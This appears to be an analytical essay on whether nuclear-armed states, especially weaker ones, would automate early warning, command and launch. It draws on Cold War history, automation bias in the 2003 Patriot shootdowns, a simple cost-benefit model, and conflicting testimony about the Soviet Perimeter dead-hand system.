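# Would weaker nuclear powers automate nuclear command and launch?

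## What does it mean to automate nuclear command and launch?

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on, orders or prevents the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most disclose little about how their systems work. Machines have done part of the work of nuclear command since the early Cold War, and automating it means giving them more. Automation ranges from a satellite that detects a rocket's heat to a system that fires missiles without further human approval. States that are weaker than their enemies may have the most reason to automate heavily, because they may doubt they could strike back after a surprise attack.

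### Striking back, and the two demands on a nuclear force

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Deterrence between nuclear-armed states rests largely on it, since an enemy that expects devastating retaliation has little to gain from striking first. A counterforce strike threatens this capability by destroying nuclear forces such as missile silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines. A decapitation strike tries to kill the leaders or cut them off from their forces, so that the surviving missiles never receive a launch order. A state can be well protected against one kind of strike and still be badly exposed to the other. For example, a fleet of hidden submarines is of little use if the only person allowed to order a launch dies in the opening minutes, unless the state has planned for that.

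Any such arrangement faces what the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that the weapons must always be available on a legitimate order, even after a devastating attack, and must never be launched by accident or without authorisation. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, adopted the phrase and wrote that US commands "have been asked to do the impossible" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). The Pentagon calls the "always" demand positive control and the "never" demand negative control.

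The demands conflict because a measure that serves one often weakens the other. An electronic lock on a warhead stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal crew that never receives the code. Giving launch authority to many officers keeps an enemy from blocking retaliation by killing one person, but it also means more people could misuse that authority or misread events. Feaver thinks the best balance changes with technology and with the threats a country faces. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a state that cares most about "always" may end up with a dead-hand system, which enables retaliation once it detects signs that the leadership has been destroyed, with or without a final human decision.

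### One attack, from sensor to launch

The American system is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) traces how it would handle a hypothetical Russian first strike. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines, and ground radars then pick up the missiles in flight. The United States wants both kinds of evidence before it concludes that it is under attack, because a fault or natural event that causes a false alarm in one sensor is unlikely to cause one in a sensor that works on a different physical principle. Parts of this detection process have been automated for decades. Computers were filtering cluttered radar returns for missile warning by around 1960, and by the 1970s software was separating missile plumes from the background in satellite data.

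Officers then work out what the signals mean in a series of scripted conferences, which begin with the warning data and bring in the president if the evidence of an attack grows stronger. An intercontinental attack may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a missile from a nearby submarine only a few minutes. A machine can combine data from many sensors and estimate whether the attack is real. It can also advise leaders on what to do. The Soviet KGB built a computer program, VRYAN, to track the balance of forces and alert the leadership when a pre-emptive strike had become necessary. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what their leaders already feared, and its output then reinforced those fears.

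The US president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, chooses among prepared options and proves his identity with codes from a card. Staff turn the decision into a short encrypted message, which goes out at once by satellite, ordinary radio and very-low-frequency signals that reach submerged submarines. Much of this process is automated. Once an operator had started it, a US network that entered service in 1968 could keep transmitting the launch message even if the enemy then destroyed the command centres. The United States and Russia can both reportedly switch their missiles to wartime targets in about ten seconds.

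At the end of the chain of command, missile crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to launch. A machine could replace these crews too. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but crews cannot recall intercontinental missiles or disable them in flight. Hays observes that the designers of the warhead locks deliberately added friction to leave room for a last human check, whereas engineers usually build AI systems for speed.

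All of this assumes that a president is alive and can be reached. If not, someone or something must establish that the leadership is dead or out of contact and pass its authority to whoever remains. A machine can also do this, by looking for signs of nuclear explosions and testing whether communication lines to the capital still work.

### Five levels of automation

Arranged in order, these tasks give a scale.

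| Level | What the machine does | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Senses possible launches and reports them | What the report means, and everything after | Infrared warning satellites |
| 2. Advice | Estimates whether an attack is under way, or recommends a response | Whether to believe it, and what to do | The Soviet VRYAN program |
| 3. Transmission | Sends orders and retargets missiles | Whether to order a launch | The US network of 1968 |
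| 4. Semi-automatic launch | Checks preset conditions and transfers authority to fire | Whether to fire | The Soviet Perimeter system, in most former officers' accounts |
| 5. Fully automatic launch | Fires when its conditions are met | Only whether to switch it on | No confirmed case |

The levels are ordered from the sensor to the weapon, and a higher level is not always more dangerous. A reliable transmission network at level 3 may well make a crisis calmer, because leaders who trust their orders to get through can wait. A misleading assessment at level 2 could start a war even with every human safeguard in place. States can also skip levels. A dead-hand system may sit at level 4 or level 5, and it matters a great deal whether a duty officer remains at the end of it.

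The scale does not specify the kind of software. A rule-based system follows if-then conditions that people have written. Airliner autopilots work this way, reliably in predictable settings and often poorly in situations that nobody foresaw. In machine learning, engineers fit the software's behaviour to data instead of writing it out. The software can then find patterns nobody specified, but it depends on the examples it was given and can be deliberately deceived. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of a given time, which now write software and work through long tasks on their own. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, judged the models of that September too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Stronger models have since replaced them. He also saw no evidence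 at that time that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions. Level 5 does not need this kind of AI, however. Feaver told the Senate that a launch sequence without humans had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought it foolhardy. This is partly why analysts dispute how much the newer software matters.

### What a state can do without machines

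A government that fears it could not retaliate after a nuclear attack can also pre-delegate instead of automating, which means authorizing subordinate officers in advance to launch under stated conditions. President Eisenhower approved pre-delegation in May 1957 for cases in which there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 book chapter, report that up to seven senior US commanders held some such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two. The US government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of these powers in 1976, and the public does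 not know whether any remain. Britain has a similar practice, in which each prime minister writes letters telling submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with home.

Pre-delegation costs little compared with communications that could survive any attack, and a president can take the authority back once contact returns. But it works only if the officer holds everything a genuine launch order requires, and Feaver and Geers conclude that such an officer could make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Under pre-delegation, an officer decides both whether the conditions for launch hold and whether to fire, whereas in a semi-automatic system (level 4) the machine determines whether the conditions hold and the officer decides only whether to fire.

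Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands. It deals mainly with the counterforce threat, since the missiles leave before the enemy's warheads can destroy them. It does less against decapitation, because it needs a leader who is alive, reachable and able to decide within minutes. It also makes the state vulnerable to false alarms. Hays uses "launch under attack" for waiting until the first warheads have exploded, but Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the US defence and state departments tend to use the term for launching before any warhead has exploded. A state can instead ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The United States deliberately leaves unclear which of these it would do.

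### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

Keeping a person in the sequence does not guarantee that the person exercises judgement, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong instruction. In nuclear warning, the first would be missing an attack and the second would be launching on a false alarm.

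The standard military example is Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that phase of the war, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were these aircraft. In both incidents the operators had the final say on firing. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the soldiers who shot down the Tornado followed their computer's recommendation, believing a missile was heading for their outpost.

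Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, warns against blaming the crews too much for this. Operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the fault was never fully fixed and training did not cover it. Crews practised routine drills in a branch whose culture prized "trusting the system without question", and they did more or less what the Army had taught them. In a later paper, which Breaking Defense (2017) quotes, Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

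A state could therefore build a system at level 4 on the scale above and find in a crisis that it behaves like level 5. We can't estimate how often this would happen from two incidents with a defensive weapon. A nuclear warning normally involves more people and more kinds of sensor than a Patriot engagement, and people sometimes overrule the machine, as a Soviet duty officer did with a false missile alarm in 1983. But a nuclear crew could easily face the conditions Hawley describes, with little time and a habit of trusting the machine.

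### Which states count as weaker

Weakness here can mean inferior conventional forces, political isolation or a small arsenal, and these do not always go together. Russia's conventional forces are inferior to NATO's combined forces, but its nuclear arsenal is large and varied, with missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines. North Korea is isolated and has a small arsenal.

Pakistan has weaker conventional forces than India and is also close to it. In May 2025 an Indian cruise missile struck an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had reason to stress the danger, but the short distance does leave Pakistan little time to respond, and Su and colleagues infer that it has a significant incentive to speed up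 its response with AI.

China fits the category least well but is the most instructive case. It is rich, and Hays describes it as becoming a nuclear near peer of Russia and the United States. Yet Horowitz and colleagues report that its officials fear they would fail to detect a sudden disarming strike. American officials worry more about false positives, which are alarms when there is no attack, while Chinese officials worry more about false negatives, which are attacks that raise no alarm. The evidence for this is thinner than it looks, since Horowitz and colleagues rely on an outsider's reading of Chinese thinking rather than a declared policy. Their source is a 2018 article by the analyst Lora Saalman, who also co-wrote the report by Su and colleagues.

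Still, it suggests that a government's confidence in its ability to retaliate matters more than how many warheads it has. That confidence depends on its sensors, on whether its leaders and communications would survive an attack, and on what the enemy can find and hit. In 1957 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower still delegated part of his authority to use them for fear that no order would come in time. China appears to have responded to its own doubts with better radars and satellites and, according to the US government, perhaps a move towards launch on warning. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and that effort.

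## Why would a weaker nuclear state accept riskier automation?

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that how much risk a government will take with automation depends on how confident it is that it could retaliate. A government that expects to lose its weapons and commanders in an attack has more to gain from a faster or more automatic response, so it may accept a higher chance of an accident. Even a small chance of malfunction may put off a government that expects them to survive, because it gains little from automation.

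An insecure state could automate early warning to respond faster, or make the launch procedure more automatic. It could also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay out longer than a crew could, or let the weapon do more of the target selection. Horowitz and colleagues describe a general tendency and do not expect any one state to do all of this.

The same reasoning affects how sensitive a government makes its warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. A state with submarines hidden at sea can still retaliate after a missed attack lands, while a state that keeps its whole force at a few known bases could lose all of it. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect states whose forces can survive an attack to rely less on automated assessments.

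Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, restated the argument for machine learning. He suggests that states that see themselves as highly vulnerable, "such as North Korea or even Pakistan", might be relatively more tempted by automation. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could follow from its sense that its conventional forces are inferior, and that American officials may be unenthusiastic because they trust their existing forces. Horowitz is predicting which states would be more tempted, and does not report that North Korea or Pakistan has automated anything.

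In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) distinguish a state's fear of decapitation from its fear of losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders have no time to decide. They add that a state losing on the battlefield might automate to make its nuclear threats more believable, a separate motive from protecting its ability to retaliate. They still expect most leaders to stop short of automating launch.

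### The trade-off as an inequality

A state gains from automating if

[a(r₀) − a(r₁)] · D > f · W

Here r₀ is the chance that the state's retaliation would survive a first strike without automation, and r₁ is the same chance with it. The yearly chance of a disarming attack, a, falls as r rises, because an enemy that expects retaliation is less likely to attack. D is the state's loss if the attack comes. Automation adds a yearly chance f of a mistaken launch, and W is the state's loss from such a launch, mostly through the enemy's reply. The left side is the expected yearly loss that automation prevents by deterring attack, and the right side is the expected yearly loss it causes through mistaken launches.

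Dividing both sides by W gives the highest f the state should tolerate, which is the fall in the chance of attack multiplied by D/W. If a mistaken launch would be as ruinous as an attack (D = W), the limit equals the fall in the chance of attack. The figures below are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's risk.

| | Insecure state | Secure state |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of attack without automation | 2% | 0.10% |
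| Yearly chance of attack with automation | 1% | 0.09% |
| Highest tolerable f, if D = W | 1% | 0.01% |

The insecure state tolerates a hundred times as much accident risk as the secure one, even if both value their survival equally and could buy the same machine. The most added risk it would accept is 1% a year, which over 30 years gives about a 26% chance of at least one mistaken launch, compared with about 0.3% for the secure state. At that limit, the insecure state is no safer overall, because it has swapped a 1% yearly chance of being attacked for a 1% yearly chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

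For the population, W could be much larger than D, because a disarming strike aimed at launchers and bunkers might spare most cities, while a mistaken launch invites retaliation from an enemy whose arsenal is intact. If W were twice as large as D, the insecure state should tolerate a risk of only 0.5% a year. But the leader may die in either case, so a leader who thinks mainly about personal survival could accept more risk than the population should want.

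The secure state gains so little because even a low chance that one of its weapons survives may be enough to deter an attack. Horowitz and colleagues make this argument, pointing out that a single missed weapon could destroy a city. If they are right, the chance of attack falls steeply as r rises from zero and then levels off. This also limits the insecurity argument, because a state with a small arsenal and a few well-hidden missiles may already be on the level part of the curve, even if its leaders do not believe it.

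The kind of automation that helps a state most also depends on whether it fears losing its weapons or its leaders. Retaliation needs both a surviving weapon and a launch order that reaches it, so r is roughly the chance that weapons survive multiplied by the chance that an order gets through. Suppose a dead-hand system raises the chance of a usable order from 30% to 90%. If the weapons have a 90% chance of surviving, r rises from 27% to 81%. If they have only a 10% chance, r rises from 3% to 9%. A dead-hand system therefore helps most when the weapons are fairly safe but the leaders are not. A state with exposed weapons would gain more from faster automated warning and a policy of launch on warning, though this would increase the danger from false alarms.

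### What the inequality leaves out

W counts only the launching state's losses, not the people killed in the country its missiles hit by mistake or anyone harmed in third countries. If the total harm were ten times the state's own loss, a planner who counted everyone would accept an f of at most 0.1% in the insecure case, instead of 1%. If f were between those two figures, automation would be reasonable for the state even though it would do more harm than good overall.

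The inequality also assumes that the enemy reacts only to the chance of retaliation. But an enemy that learns of an automated launch system may fear that it will malfunction and, in a crisis, strike before it does. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that undermining strategic stability, the absence of any incentive to strike first, may make a nuclear-armed state more likely to escalate deliberately. If that fear adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of attack, the insecure state's tolerable f drops from 1% to 0.5%. If it adds a full point, automation brings no benefit.

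Horowitz and colleagues suggest that faster reactions might help a state that automates alone but harm both sides once its rival automates too. They refer to the economist Thomas Schelling's "premium on haste", the advantage a side gains in a war by starting it.

One omitted effect favours automation. According to former Soviet officers, the Soviet dead-hand system was meant to calm leaders who might otherwise have felt they had to launch on an ambiguous warning, before their weapons were destroyed. A leader who is confident that retaliation will happen anyway can wait to see whether the attack is real. If the alternative is launching on warning, a dead-hand system might prevent more mistaken launches than it causes, which would make f negative. The inequality would then favour automation even for a fairly secure state. The size and sign of f therefore depend on what the state would do without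 the system.

A government has to estimate all of these quantities, and its estimates may be wrong. If it comes to believe that an enemy's new surveillance technology has exposed its missiles, Horowitz and colleagues expect it to take dangerous precautions whether or not the belief is correct. It may also misjudge f. Horowitz expects users of a new technology to be overconfident at first, then too distrustful, before their expectations match its real performance. He thinks the overconfident period is the most dangerous for stability. In the example above, a government that put f at 0.2% when it was really 3% would automate and become less safe. Good performance in peacetime would do little to correct the mistake, because it gives almost no evidence of how the system would behave in a nuclear crisis.

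### Other ways to get the same assurance

So far, this section has compared automation only with doing nothing. Su and colleagues note that a state which fears falling behind may automate further, but may also diversify its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning. Using one of these options can reduce the benefit of adding another. Suppose the insecure state first buys mobile missiles, which cut its yearly risk of attack from 2% to 1.2%. If automation would then lower that risk to 1%, it would contribute only 0.2 percentage points, so the state should tolerate an f of 0.2% instead of 1%.

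Mobile missiles and submarines are probably the strongest alternatives to automation. To disarm a state that has them, an attacker must find and track every launcher, pass its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves or fires. According to Horowitz and colleagues, searchers hunting a submarine must detect it, confirm what it is, fix its position and hold contact until an armed platform arrives, which can take hours or even days. They would have to do this to the whole fleet at nearly the same time. Better AI may shorten some steps, but Horowitz and colleagues doubted that it would make the whole task feasible.

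Extra warheads can help too, if the state spreads them out enough to give the attacker more to hit. Horowitz concedes in a footnote that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launch vehicles might reduce the need for the more dangerous uses of AI. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a state that gives up missiles in fixed silos no longer has to launch them on warning, so a false alarm puts it under less pressure. That option suits a country with submarines to fall back on, but a state that has only vulnerable missiles would disarm itself by giving them up.

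Unlike these measures, pre-delegating launch authority solves the problem of decapitation. For example, the letters that British prime ministers write for submarine captains need no sensors and can't malfunction, though a captain can misread the situation. This approach requires leaders to trust their captains, and some don't.

A poor state might still prefer automation because submarines are expensive and take years to build. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that weaker nuclear powers may see uncrewed aircraft as a cheaper, longer-range alternative to bombers, although the cheaper ones would also be easier to shoot down. But automated launch also requires spending on sensors. The Soviet dead-hand system reportedly used light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Detecting missiles in flight requires radars and, ideally, satellites. A state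 that can afford only a few sensors has fewer ways to check one against another, so it would probably face a higher f.

### Would militaries accept it?

Horowitz himself raises the objection that armed forces want control over their weapons, especially weapons of mass destruction. They also want systems that work, and an algorithm that nobody can test against a real nuclear attack is hard to trust. Political leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. He concludes that a military that feels at risk of decapitation might in theory fully automate its early warning, but is less likely to do so in practice.

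American practice fits this. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said of the planned B-21 bomber, "I like the man in the loop". Russian officers have been less reluctant, at least in public. In 2012 a Russian air force general said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, takes the objection further, arguing that no government is likely to delegate launch to a machine because leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives. It argues that authoritarian leaders are the least inclined to delegate. China, for example, reserves launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. It adds that militaries feel little pressure to use AI here, since nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen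 in advance. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

This is good evidence that China is not about to put an AI model in charge of its missiles. It is weaker evidence about a rule-based dead-hand system, which doesn't need the kind of AI in those requests, and a state's most secret programme is unlikely to appear in published requests anyway. The point about leaders is also weaker for a dead-hand system, the case that matters most here, because such a system takes over only when the leader can no longer decide. By then, the alternatives are an officer's decision or no retaliation at all.

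Many of the people who reject automated launch work in secure states. Peters (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation in Washington, judges in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Oliver Guest reports in *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, a set of research notes for Rethink Priorities, that senior military and government figures at SIPRI workshops seemed to find automated launch systems crazy, but he warns that they may have had reasons to hide their real views. If insecurity makes states more willing to automate, we would expect people in secure states to oppose automation, so their opposition is only weak evidence against the insecurity argument. Testimony from Pakistani or North Korean planners would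 be much stronger evidence.

Secure states do not all agree either. Lin writes that no serious proposal to entrust a computer with the launch decision has emerged, but two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs a dead-hand system of its own. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this argument to the fear of decapitation. US policy still calls for a human in the loop, but the argument suggests that this fear can make automation attractive even in a country with one of the world's largest arsenals.

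Officers' resistance to automation probably also depends on the task. Those who would refuse to let a machine fire may welcome one that sorts radar data or transmits orders, as American officers have for decades. If insecurity pushes states to automate, they will probably automate warning and the transmission of orders before they automate the decision to launch. However, a military's reluctance matters only if it has a say in the decision to automate. Horowitz notes that political leaders who expect wars at machine speed may push for faster adoption than their armed forces want.

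### A few cases and no statistical test

The insecurity argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Horowitz says that AI's integration into nuclear systems is at too early a stage to assess its effects empirically, and that whether vulnerable states are more tempted to automate remains to be tested in the years ahead. With only nine nuclear-armed states, researchers have too few cases for a statistical test. They also can't tell which states considered automation and turned it down.

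The known cases only partly fit the claim that insecurity leads states to automate launch. The Soviet Union feared decapitation and, by most accounts, built a dead-hand system. The United States had a similar fear in 1957 but turned to pre-delegation, and China has invested in better sensors and in AI to support decisions. These cases fit at least as well with a weaker claim, that insecure governments look for some remedy and automation is one of several.

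Insecurity is also hard to separate from other explanations. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship with a large technical establishment, and many of its leaders had trained as engineers. Horowitz and colleagues think this training may have made them more inclined to believe a computer's figures. Analysts who infer that Russia feels insecure partly because it is building uncrewed nuclear weapons would also be reasoning in a circle if they then used those weapons as evidence that insecurity leads to automation. A fair test would compare the dates on which leaders approved each system with separate evidence of what they feared and when. The Soviet case comes closest to allowing such a test because some of the officers involved later gave interviews, although their accounts conflict.

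## What has Russia automated in Perimeter and Poseidon?

Perimeter is a dead-hand system that the Soviet Union built during the Cold War, in which machines help establish whether the conditions for retaliation hold. Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. People launch it, and machines then steer it.

### The fear behind Perimeter

David Hoffman, who wrote the late Cold War history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s. NATO was then preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe, a few minutes' flight from the western Soviet Union. Vitaly Katayev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms, later said that their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. The US government maintained that the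 Pershing IIs could not reach Moscow either.

American submarines were another worry. Their early missiles were accurate enough only to hit cities, but newer ones could increasingly threaten bunkers and silos from waters near the Soviet coast. An attack from the United States itself would leave more time to respond. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had run the control systems for the Soviet missile force, described the timing in a December 1992 interview printed in the National Security Archive's *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*. Satellites would detect the launches about 30 minutes before impact, and radars would confirm them about 14 minutes before. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready. The leaders could therefore take ten minutes to decide and still fire in time. A missile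 from a nearby submarine would take away most or all of those ten minutes.

The dates fit this account only in part. The Soviet defence ministry ordered Perimeter's development in 1974, flight tests began in 1979, and the system entered service in January 1985. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in late 1983, and the US Navy did not deploy Trident D5, its most accurate submarine missile, until 1990. Fear of these weapons may have kept the project going, but it can't explain why the project began. Korobushin said he had firmly believed from the mid-1970s that the United States was able and willing to strike first, so a more general fear of a US first strike may have been enough to start it.

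The Soviets also had an American model to copy. The US Air Force had put radio transmitters on some of its Minuteman missiles, so that a missile in flight could broadcast a launch order if other links failed. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the Soviet General Staff, said that the Americans had this first and "we built the same type of system".

### From the switch to the command rockets

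Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, described its logic to the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009:

1. In a crisis, a senior leader switches the system on. Until then it lies largely dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works. If a link does, and no further sign of attack appears for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system treats the leaders as alive and shuts down.
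4. If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If those officers decide to fire, special command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

On this account Perimeter is a rule-based system and needs no machine learning.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the Russian analyst Pavel Podvig, gives a similar list of conditions. A command centre can launch with its own codes if it has lost contact with the supreme commander, if sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, and if the supreme commander authorised this kind of retaliation beforehand. The last condition is pre-delegation. Perimeter therefore adds a machine to pre-delegation rather than replacing it, and the machine limits when officers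 can use the authority they have received.

The command rockets are the best-documented part of the system. They exist because nuclear explosions could wreck the cables and radio stations that would otherwise carry the launch order. According to Korobushin, their silos could withstand 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than double the figure he gave for ordinary missile silos. In flight, the rockets transmit the order and the unlocking codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missilery.info, a website on the history of missile technology, reports that the developers set aside ten rockets for flight tests, but the state commission was satisfied after seven launches. During the tests, intercontinental missiles of three types took off on orders from a command rocket in the air. Engineers later fitted the launchers and command posts of the whole missile force with receivers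 for the rockets' signals.

According to the chapter in Podvig's book, missiles in silos can launch without any action by their crews once the signal arrives. Submarines and bombers can also receive the order, but people still operate them. The officers in the bunker are therefore the last people who could stop the silo missiles. In the American sequence, by contrast, two people at the end of the chain have to check the order and act on it.

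### Was Perimeter ever fully automatic?

Much of the direct testimony comes from interviews that the contractor BDM conducted for the Pentagon during and shortly after the Soviet collapse. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published them in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Four of the witnesses, Korobushin, Katayev, Danilevich and Viktor Surikov, discussed an automatic trigger for the command rockets. Danilevich, whose taped interview is also in the National Security Archive collection, had directed the writing of the General Staff's secret manual on strategy. Surikov had been deputy director of the missile industry's central research institute, and he said in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Viktor M Surikov* that he and his staff had designed the trigger.

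Western and Russian researchers later published their own accounts of Perimeter. Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution researcher and former Minuteman launch officer, brought it to public attention in the New York Times in October 1993. Books by Podvig and Hoffman followed.

| Who | Did the Soviets deploy an automatic trigger? | What fires the command rockets once the system is on? |
|---|---|---|
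| Korobushin, 1992 | Yes, but it stays off except in a crisis | Sensors for light, radioactivity and overpressure |
| Katayev, 1993 | He spoke of it as existing | Sensors, after a leader has released the block on them |
| Danilevich, 1992 | No, it was too dangerous | He gave conflicting descriptions |
| Surikov, 1993 | No, the chief of the General Staff rejected it | He did not say |
| Blair, 1993 | Yes | Sensors, plus a break in contact with top commanders |
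| Podvig's book, 2001 | No, by all indications | A human order from a command centre |
| Hoffman, 2009 | No, the Soviets considered it and dropped it | Three duty officers in a bunker |

No one cited in the table disputes that the Soviets built command rockets, or that engineers at least worked on a trigger that would fire them without a human decision. Those who describe how the system works agree that someone has to switch it on first. The sources disagree about whether the automatic trigger ever went into service.

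Surikov and Korobushin contradict each other. Surikov said that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Nine months earlier, Korobushin had told the same interviewer that the trigger was in place.

Danilevich's denial is less clear than later summaries suggest. He first said that after a massive hit, confirmed by seismic readings, a rocket would go up and signal "the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons". A little later he said that the Soviets had rejected an automatic system because it could cause an accidental nuclear war, but the transcriber could not make out part of that sentence. He may have meant that people decide whether to launch the signal rockets, which then launch the missiles automatically. This ambiguity about "automatic" could also explain some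 of the other disagreement, but not Korobushin's claim that sensors would trigger the signal rockets.

Korobushin and Katayev's combined testimony is also weaker than it looks. BDM's interviewers tried to question people separately to keep them from influencing each other, but Katayev sat in on Korobushin's interview. Katayev gave a firm date, the early 1980s, but he was answering a question about the rockets, not the trigger, and Perimeter entered service later. Korobushin raised the subject when asked about a 1980 US directive on nuclear targeting, and he used it to argue that the American plan would have been futile. He may have been boasting. Surikov, by contrast, had no obvious reason to falsely claim that his own design was rejected.

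The researchers who describe a human decision share sources, so they provide less independent support than their number suggests. According to the notes to the chapter in Podvig's book, almost no information about Russian command and control is public, and the chapter's description rests on a few reports, mainly Blair's, with some material from Yarynich. Hoffman also relied heavily on Yarynich. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists thought Blair's theory unlikely but by no means impossible. Blair later changed his wording, and by 2007 he was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic".

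A semi-automatic system still seems most likely. The account of the rejection is specific, comes from a man who had worked on the trigger, and matches what Yarynich said, who also knew the system from the inside. But no document has settled the matter, and we can't dismiss Korobushin, because he was the officer responsible for control systems.

According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the automatic plan would have let a leader activate the command post at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would then have launched unless a stop order arrived within a certain time. This resembles a timer more than Surikov's set of sensors, so Soviet engineers may have worked on more than one automatic design. The Soviets were worried, according to the chapter, that nobody would be able to stop the countdown once it had begun. If Surikov is right about who made the decision, the designers and the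 party's industrial chief wanted the automatic trigger and the military refused it. This fits the view that armed forces are reluctant to give up control of their weapons.

It is harder to know how much the officers in the bunker would decide for themselves. The three of them would be cut off from their superiors, with sensors indicating nuclear explosions and a procedure to follow. Because they were drilled to carry out launch orders, they might treat the transfer of authority as an order to launch. But they might also see no point in firing if they knew their country had already been destroyed. Public accounts do not make clear whether Soviet rules allowed them to refuse.

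### Why keep a dead hand secret?

The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, although a threat can deter only an enemy that knows about it. According to Yarynich, the system was partly meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who could switch it on after an uncertain warning and wait instead of firing. This would work whether or not the Americans knew about the system.

The secrecy could have more ordinary explanations. The Soviet government hid nearly everything about its nuclear forces, and an enemy that knew where the bunker and the command rockets were could have targeted them. The people who later described Perimeter as a calming influence had helped build it, and after the Cold War they had good reason to present it as benign.

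How much Perimeter eased the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch quickly depends on what they would have done without it, and the witnesses disagree about that too. Korobushin said that the main goal of his control system was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. If that was the plan, Perimeter gave leaders a safer alternative. But Gennady Khromov, who spent decades at the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, insisted that the Soviet Union had never relied on launch on warning and would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory before giving the order. In that case leaders were already under less pressure, and Perimeter made less difference.

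Surikov was more pessimistic than either. He said the basic Soviet position was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and still work. Such leaders had the most to gain from reassurance, but Perimeter could only partly reassure them, because it could get an order through to the missiles but could not protect the missiles themselves. Danilevich thought mobile missiles and submarines could survive an attack. By his account, Soviet planners believed a protected reserve of a tenth of the original arsenal could do unacceptable damage.

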